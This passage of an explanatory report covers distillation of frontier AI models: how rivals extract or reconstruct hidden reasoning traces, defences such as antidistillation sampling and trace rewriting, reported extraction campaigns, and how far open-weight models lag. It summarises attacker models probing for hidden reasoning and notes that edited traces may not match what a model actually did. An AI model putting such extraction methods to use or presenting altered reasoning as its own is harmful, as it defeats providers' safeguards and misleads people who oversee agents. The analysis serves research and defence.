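These shortened traces probably taught more than a commercial summary would, because the models that wrote them were instructed to keep the essential steps, whereas a provider can leave those steps out. The choice of what to keep seems to matter, since shortened traces usually taught more than full traces that Griot and colleagues cut off at the same length. Most of the test questions were also multiple choice, which is very different from the extended programming and security work in the companies' own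 experiments.

Longer reinforcement learning might close the gap further. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that researchers usually test a defence immediately after distillation, although a serious rival would keep training. They found that some defences that look effective at that stage fail after reinforcement learning. After that training, simple attacks using data that customers can easily get improved reasoning as much as attacks that extract the full hidden traces.

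That conflicts with OpenAI's result, in which a gap of 8 to 10 points remained. OpenAI's students got only light reinforcement learning, and security tasks may depend more on details that summaries omit. Either could explain the difference, but nobody has tested both kinds of task with the same students and the same amount of further training. *Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary*, a related conference paper, notes that conflicting results on distillation and reinforcement learning make it hard to tell why leading models' traces are valuable.

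### Reconstructed traces

A rival can also fill in the missing reasoning. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) had a separate model write a plausible reasoning trace for each of a commercial model's answers, then trained student models on the result. In the first version of the study, from March 2026, the commercial model was OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. A Qwen student with 7 billion weights scored 77.6 per cent on the mathematics test MATH500 when trained with reconstructed traces, compared with 56.8 per cent when trained on answers and summaries alone. On JEEBench, which covers physics, chemistry and mathematics, it scored 42.3 per cent with the traces and 11.7 per cent without them.

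Much of that improvement consisted of avoiding damage. The revised version, which uses GPT-5.4 mini as the teacher, also gives scores for the untrained student:

| What the Qwen student trained on | MATH500 (%) | JEEBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 71.2 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries | 19.8 | 1.6 |
| Reconstructed traces | 76.0 | 43.7 |
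| R1's published traces | 72.2 | 43.7 |

Training the student model on answers and summaries made it far worse than not training it at all, so using that version as the baseline exaggerates the benefit of training on reconstructed traces. Compared with the untrained student, training on the traces added about 5 points in mathematics and 15 on JEEBench, but nothing in programming.

Even those gains may owe little to GPT-5.4 mini. The model that wrote the traces had learned to do so from R1, which shows its reasoning openly. A student trained directly on R1's traces, without GPT-5.4 mini, did equally well on JEEBench and a little worse on MATH500. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that R1 is about as strong as GPT-5.4 mini, and expect reconstruction to be most useful when the commercial model is much stronger than any other model the rival has.

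They approximated that situation by replacing R1 with a much weaker published model. The student scored 31.6 per cent on JEEBench after training on the reconstructed traces, compared with 19.7 per cent after training on the weak model's own traces. This suggests that some of GPT-5.4 mini's skill reached the student. But the student had scored 28.3 per cent before this training, so the gain was only about three percentage points.

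A test with R1 as the teacher shows how much the summaries reveal. Because R1's real traces are public, Zhang and colleagues could compare them with reconstructions made with the weak model's help. Training on the real traces raised the student's JEEBench score from 28.3 to 43.7 per cent. Reconstructions based on answers and summaries raised it to 36.3, about half the gain, and those based on answers alone raised it to only 29.7. Withholding summaries would therefore have removed most of the benefit for a rival that had only a weak model. But when R1 helped with the reconstruction, GPT-5.4 mini's answers alone were enough to raise the student's score to 41.6.

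The students remained far behind their teachers. GPT-5.4 mini scored 85.1 per cent on JEEBench, nearly twice the best student's score with 10,000 examples. With 15,000 examples, the student's score rose slightly, to 44.5 per cent. Collecting 10,000 answers and summaries cost only $173, so price is not a barrier at this scale.

### Text that teaches badly

A provider that wants to show its model's traces could instead make them poor training data for other models. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposes changing how the provider's model picks each token, favouring tokens that suit the problem but would worsen the performance of a student model trained on them.

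The provider doesn't know which student a rival will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in. It calculates which small change to the stand-in's weights would most increase its errors on a set of problems. It then makes two copies, one moved slightly in that direction (P₊) and one moved slightly the opposite way (P₋). If a token v is more probable under P₊, training on it should push a student towards more errors. The expected harm is

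Δ(v) = [ln P₊(v) − ln P₋(v)]/2ε,

where ε is the size of the change. At an ordinary temperature, the teacher then picks v with a probability proportional to

T(v) · e^(λΔ(v)),

where T is its normal probability and λ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose two words would continue a solution equally well, and the teacher normally picks them 60 and 40 per cent of the time. If λΔ is 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second, the new probabilities are 48 and 52 per cent. Many such small shifts add up over a long trace.

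The method made students worse, but it also made the teacher less accurate. On MMLU, a broad set of examination questions, the teacher normally scored 72 per cent and a student trained on its traces scored 52. With the defence on, the teacher lost about 4 points and the student's score fell to as low as 40. Making the teacher's choices random enough to lower its accuracy by the same amount left the student at about 52. The stand-in and the real student came from different model families, so the provider didn't need to guess the rival's base model.

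The 4-point drop in accuracy affects every customer, whether or not they intend to train a model. The teacher gets 32 answers in 100 wrong instead of 28, a seventh more mistakes. The defence also makes the text worse. *Antidistillation Sampling*, a talk on the method, shows traces that are mostly sensible but have stray fragments of computer code in a school problem about money. The speaker expects that a rival could write filters to get around it.

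Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, avoid the loss of accuracy. The teacher solves the problem normally, and a second model rewrites the trace to make it less useful for training, while keeping the answer correct and the text coherent. The researchers tried many instructions for the rewriting model and kept those that did the most damage to a set of test students.

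This rewriting reduced students' accuracy by up to 61.3 per cent, while the teacher did as well as before or slightly better. Stronger students lost more accuracy, perhaps because they learned the faulty patterns more thoroughly. A similar rewriting step can plant a watermark, a particular response to a particular trigger that a student learns in training. The provider can later test a suspect model for the watermark with almost no false alarms, which could help prove copying but doesn't prevent it.

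Both defences work only if the rival trains on the traces it receives. Zhang and colleagues note that a rival can discard them and reconstruct new ones from the correct answers. Experiments by Javaheri and colleagues also suggest that reinforcement learning could repair some of the harm, since it rewards correct answers regardless of the reasoning style a student starts with.

Altered traces can also mislead customers who want to know how the model reached an answer. Because the traces were edited for a different purpose, they may no longer match what the model did, even if they are fluent and coherent.

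Companies can also weaken answers for selected customers. In June 2026, the programmer Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's announcement that it would make Claude Fable 5 less effective for some work on competing models without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. Its measures against distillation attempts, by contrast, are visible to the user. A hidden limit is harder for a rival to work around, but a customer affected by mistake can't tell a deliberately weakened answer from an ordinary failure.

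### Counting what distillers take

OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported large improvements in protecting traces. OpenAI had six attacking models try to extract hidden reasoning, using only the information an outside customer would have and changing their tactics in response to the target's replies. The average success rate for extracting the reasoning behind an earlier answer fell from 54.0 per cent with GPT-6 Astra's original safeguards to 0.2 per cent with GPT-6.2 Astra. For the question the model was currently answering, the rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 per cent.

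If attempts succeeded independently at the average rate, a trace that once took about two attempts would now take 500. But successes may not be independent, because a rival that found one reliable trick could repeat it until OpenAI noticed. An average over six attackers is also weak evidence about the best trick a determined group could find. 日本時事新聞 points out that the two sets of figures also come from different generations of model.

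Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates, from early evidence in real traffic rather than staged attacks, that the company's new methods reduced the amount of data distillers harvested by 90 to 99 per cent. The figure refers to reasoning tokens, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). It covers Anthropic's own platform and depends on how well the company can recognise distillers, because distillers' traffic that looks innocent wouldn't be counted.

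Neither company's figure measures how skilled rivals' students become. In the Thinking Machines experiment, the student's AIME score rose by about four percentage points with each doubling of the data. As a rough guess from that trend, dividing the number of examples by 10 would lower the score of a rival's student by about 13 points, and dividing by 100 would lower it by about 27. The trend may not hold over such a wide range, and it comes from a different student and teacher.

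The true loss could be much smaller if the rival finds substitutes. It can still train on answers and summaries, keep the traces it collected earlier, or use published models that show all their reasoning. 许 reports Anthropic's warning that distillers can turn to less protected models, so one company's efforts may achieve little unless others join in. A better way to measure the loss would be to train a student on everything a rival could still collect, add reinforcement learning, and compare the result with a student that had the full traces. Javaheri and colleagues come closest to such a test, and their results are the least encouraging for the defences.

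### The price for people who check the work

These limits also affect ordinary customers. Long-running programs often shorten a conversation by replacing old messages with a summary or trimming tool results. With GPT-6.2, these edits make the system discard the reasoning that came after the edited text. The model then has to redo that reasoning, which takes more time and money and sometimes gives a worse answer. OpenAI advises developers to add to the history without changing it, or to use its own tool for shortening conversations.

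Some customers also trigger the safeguards by accident. Anthropic says it wrongly flags fewer than 0.1 per cent of legitimate requests, and it charges for those it wrongly flags too. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's November document gives no such rate. Anthropic has also given up what it calls meaningful revenue by refusing distillers' requests for trillions of tokens.

For people who supervise AI agents, losing the reasoning trace may matter more than any of this. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need them to trace what an agent did. The reasoning is not always reliable, but problems often show up there first. Without it, an agent that has stopped following instructions may run longer before anyone intervenes.

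A summary only partly replaces the hidden reasoning. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 mini's summaries were typically about a quarter as long as the reasoning itself, and customers cannot check what the rest contained. The provider can still monitor the full trace, but customers must rely on it to notice and report problems. Hiding the trace may sacrifice less oversight with GPT-6 Astra, whose traces are harder to monitor anyway.

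Checking a model's reasoning takes far less text than copying its abilities. A customer who wants to know why an agent deleted a file needs one trace, while DeepSeek trained its student models on hundreds of thousands. A provider could therefore show full traces to customers it has identified, in quantities too small to train a strong student, and watch for buyers who collect many on the same subject. Javaheri and colleagues likewise suggest that defences applied to whole batches of requests could work better than protecting each response separately. The provider would need a reliable way to recognise when thousands of accounts belong to one buyer.

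## How fast capabilities have spread despite the limits

By the time OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their defences in 2026, rivals had collected far more text from American models than DeepSeek used to train the smaller models it distilled from R1. Reports of these campaigns, and measurements of how far followers trail leaders, give some idea of how quickly abilities spread when companies try to prevent it, but the channel they spread through is much harder to identify.

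### The reported campaigns

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

*Adversarial Distillation: China's Campaign to Extract American AI Capabilities* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that rivals extracted 150 to 400 billion tokens from American models. That is 35 to 90 times the 4.3 billion tokens used to train the models distilled from R1. At 17 bits per token, the text would take up at most 320 to 850 gigabytes. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 500 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, so the rivals may have taken roughly as many bits through the narrow channel as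 they would have by stealing a complete model.

Collecting the text seems to cause little delay. During MiniMax's campaign, Anthropic released a new model, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to it. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security.

The number of exchanges is a poor guide to their value. DeepSeek had the fewest, but it used some to have Claude grade answers, then used the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. A simple program can check a sum, but only a strong model can judge whether another model has translated a large program into a new language without breaking it. A grade can be as short as one bit, and the rival doesn't need to see how the grader reached it, so hiding reasoning traces does little to prevent this use.

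OpenAI's case from the summer of 2026 involved much less text. *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company noticed a low level of suspicious activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it counted 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted the pattern, an average of four per user. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the operation. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot but published no technical evidence.

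Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made a broader accusation that September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and call distillation the core of these companies' AI strategy. The agencies say the companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, and that this made their development much faster and cheaper.

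Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It lists 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, as the timeline in Lambert's lecture *Open Language Models* (2026) confirms, and most of the 12 models came out later, including GPT-5 in August 2025. DeepSeek could have used these later models to train updated versions of V3 and R1, but not the originals.

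### The dispute over how much distillation matters

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory on 9 September. It said the accusations had no factual or legal basis and called distillation a widely used, neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard method at a private meeting in Chengdu in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments.

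An American official familiar with those talks told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. None of the three gave figures that could settle the matter.

Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and found that distillation had become common in industry. Some projects were small. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to build 10,750 training examples for a Qwen model with 72 billion weights. They warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

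CNAS argues that well-funded companies in a highly competitive market would be unlikely to run such large campaigns unless they were worthwhile. The campaigns are good evidence that the companies expect some benefit, but they don't show that the benefit is large. At the prices Zhang and colleagues paid for their data, even a modest improvement could justify millions of queries.

### How far behind the followers are

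Most measurements compare the best closed models, whose weights are secret, with the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes an open model's score on a common index and finds the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high. The lag is the time between that day and the open model's release.

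Kimi K3.1 Pro, for instance, scored 337 when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier. By 3 December no open model had done better, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

Other groups use different tests. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete, using data from the evaluator METR. Together with Raschka's figures, they provide a rough series:

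| Date | What was compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B at release (Raschka) | 71 days |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 at release (Raschka) | 130 days |
| October 2025 | Average for leading open models (Epoch AI) | 3 months |
| January to May 2026 | Average for leading open models (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 at release (Raschka) | 95 days |
| September 2026 | Length of tasks (Mozilla) | 4.4 months |
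| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro at release (Raschka) | 64 days |
| December 2026 | Amazon Ergo at release (Raschka) | 175 days |

The lag has mostly stayed between two and six months, with no clear trend. Part of the variation comes from timing, because the lag grows until somebody releases a better open model and then drops suddenly. Mozilla notes that the gap resets with every release cycle.

The followers are further behind in cybersecurity. In October 2026, Barry found in Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 matched the scores that the closed leaders had reached six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute had estimated a lag of four to seven months that July, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The two groups used different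 tests, so the higher figure in October doesn't mean the gap widened. The institute treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

All these lags could be too short. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. The public benchmarks understated the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn three months into nearly six. However, people who run private tests often use outside companies to host the open models, and poor hosting can make a model look worse than it is. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that each benchmark suits models from a particular era, so no single set works for comparisons over several years. Strong models all get nearly full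 marks on an old test, which hides the differences between them.

The leading companies also have models that nobody outside can use. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed results for three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model did considerably better than Fable 5.2. Followers are therefore further behind the leading companies' internal models than behind the models those companies sell. They also can't distil an unreleased model, because they can't get its outputs.

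### Before and after the new restrictions

The lag for Moonshot's models shrank after the summer of 2026, although it should have grown if the restrictions on outputs had slowed the spread of abilities. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July, around the time OpenAI stopped the extraction campaign. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November, after OpenAI and Anthropic had begun to tighten their protections. It matched a model that Anthropic had released around 1 September, just as Anthropic's rules for new accounts took effect.

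This comparison is weak evidence of whether the restrictions worked. Moonshot could have trained K3.1 Pro on text it had collected earlier, and the lag might have been even shorter without the restrictions. Two releases from one company are also too few to separate an effect from ordinary variation. OpenAI's strongest protections came with GPT-6.2 Astra, and its new terms of use took effect on 20 November, so models trained entirely under the new rules may not appear until 2027.

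The leaders' pace has also changed. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed how well OpenAI's base models predict a fixed collection of the company's code. The logarithm of perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At those rates, a three-month lag meant a gap of roughly 0.006 in the earlier period and 0.04 in the later one. Followers who stayed three months behind OpenAI would have had to speed up about sevenfold. An unchanged lag could therefore mean that abilities are spreading much faster, or that whatever sped up OpenAI's research also sped up its rivals'.

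Comparing companies doesn't solve the problem either. On 3 December, Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about three months further behind than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The US agencies accuse Moonshot, but not Amazon, of distillation, which could explain the gap. But the companies also differ in staff, data, computing power and priorities, and any of these could explain it too.

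The agencies say that Moonshot used significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but the timing limits how much of K3's ability this distillation can explain. By Raschka's dates, Fable 5 became available around 9 June and Moonshot released K3's weights in July, so Moonshot had less than eight weeks to collect the data and train on it. That is enough time for late-stage training, but Moonshot must have built most of K3's abilities earlier, perhaps with the help of older American models.

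### Other ways for abilities to spread

Published weights spread abilities without any further contact with the original developer. CNAS points out that once one Chinese company has distilled an American model and published the result, other Chinese developers can freely distil from that. Abilities also spread from China to the United States. Hsiao (2026) describes in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* how American developers were building products on Chinese open models by July 2026.

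A company can also benefit from a model without training on its outputs. According to the US agencies, MiniMax used Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code to write and analyse its own software. If that made MiniMax's engineers more productive, it helped the company build better models. MiniMax has also said that its M2.7 model assisted in its own training, so a developer with capable enough models may need less outside help.

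Better training methods may matter most. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in models' abilities in recent years, though he still regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource for research. According to 机器之心, Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, in many cases far fewer.

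RAND had already noted that such methods can be compact. At Hinton's 100 bits per sentence, a ten-page description with 30 sentences per page contains only 30,000 bits, or less than 4 kilobytes. Engineers who change jobs take such knowledge with them, and researchers at different companies can make the same discovery independently because they read the same papers and work on the same problems.

Anthropic treats even short passages of text as valuable to competitors. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* presents METR's findings on how much AI was speeding up research at the company. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of withholding information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk.

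Public research has brought large improvements too. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better model designs and training procedures cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 3.7, and better data cut it by a factor of 12. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44. Any developer could have obtained these improvements without distilling a competitor's model. However, the experiments used at most 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of 10²⁶, and measured progress on fairly easy tests.

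The importance of data makes it harder to separate methods from distillation. Some improvements in data come from short rules for filtering web pages, which spread as easily as any other method. Others come from large collections of good examples, which a rival can obtain by querying a stronger model. If such examples made a follower's training more efficient, the follower would seem to have made algorithmic progress of its own.

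A rival that learns a method may not be able to use it. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In Davidson's invented example, a design makes training about 10% more efficient at 10²⁰ operations but four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A developer with few chips would gain almost nothing from learning about it. Export controls on chips could therefore limit the value of leaked methods, even though they can't stop the leaks.

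### A comparison that would isolate the channel

CNAS describes the most direct test: training the same base model twice, with and without the distilled data, under otherwise identical conditions. Outside analysts don't have the Chinese companies' base models or private training data, and the distilled data is scattered among several American services. The training runs would also cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Patterns in existing models can have more than one explanation. For example, Chinese models are closer to American ones in programming than on abstract puzzles, which could equally be because programming is easier to distil or because Chinese developers put more effort into it to earn more money.

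A smaller experiment could still measure the effect of narrowing a channel. Researchers would start several student models from the same base model and give each one everything a real rival could get elsewhere, including published traces and open-weight teachers. One student would receive nothing from the protected model. The others would receive different amounts of its answers alone, its answers with summaries, or its full traces. All the students would then train with reinforcement learning until they stopped improving.

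The most useful result would be the computing each student needs to reach a fixed score. If C(s) is the computing needed to reach the score s, the ratio

C(s) with the narrow channel / C(s) with the wide channel

gives the extra cost that the restriction imposes. A ratio of 1.2 would mean a minor expense, while a ratio of 10 might put the ability out of reach for a developer with few chips. A gap in scores after a fixed amount of training, which is what OpenAI reported, can't distinguish these cases. The researchers could also test each student for dispositions such as cheating, since the same restriction might affect those differently.

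Such an experiment would leave out how companies react, such as by hiring more people or buying data elsewhere. A provider could study those reactions by introducing its restrictions for one group of skills at a time, in random order, and tracking how far rivals' models lag in each. Suppose the lag grows from four months to six for the protected skills and from four to five for the others. If both groups would otherwise have changed equally, the restrictions added one month to the lag.

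That estimate could be too high or too low. A rival might shift its effort to the unprotected skills, which would make the restriction look more effective than it was. If training on unprotected skills also improved the protected ones, the restriction would look less effective than it was. The provider would need to follow several releases from each rival, and Moonshot's last two were about four months apart, so a clear answer would probably take more than a year.
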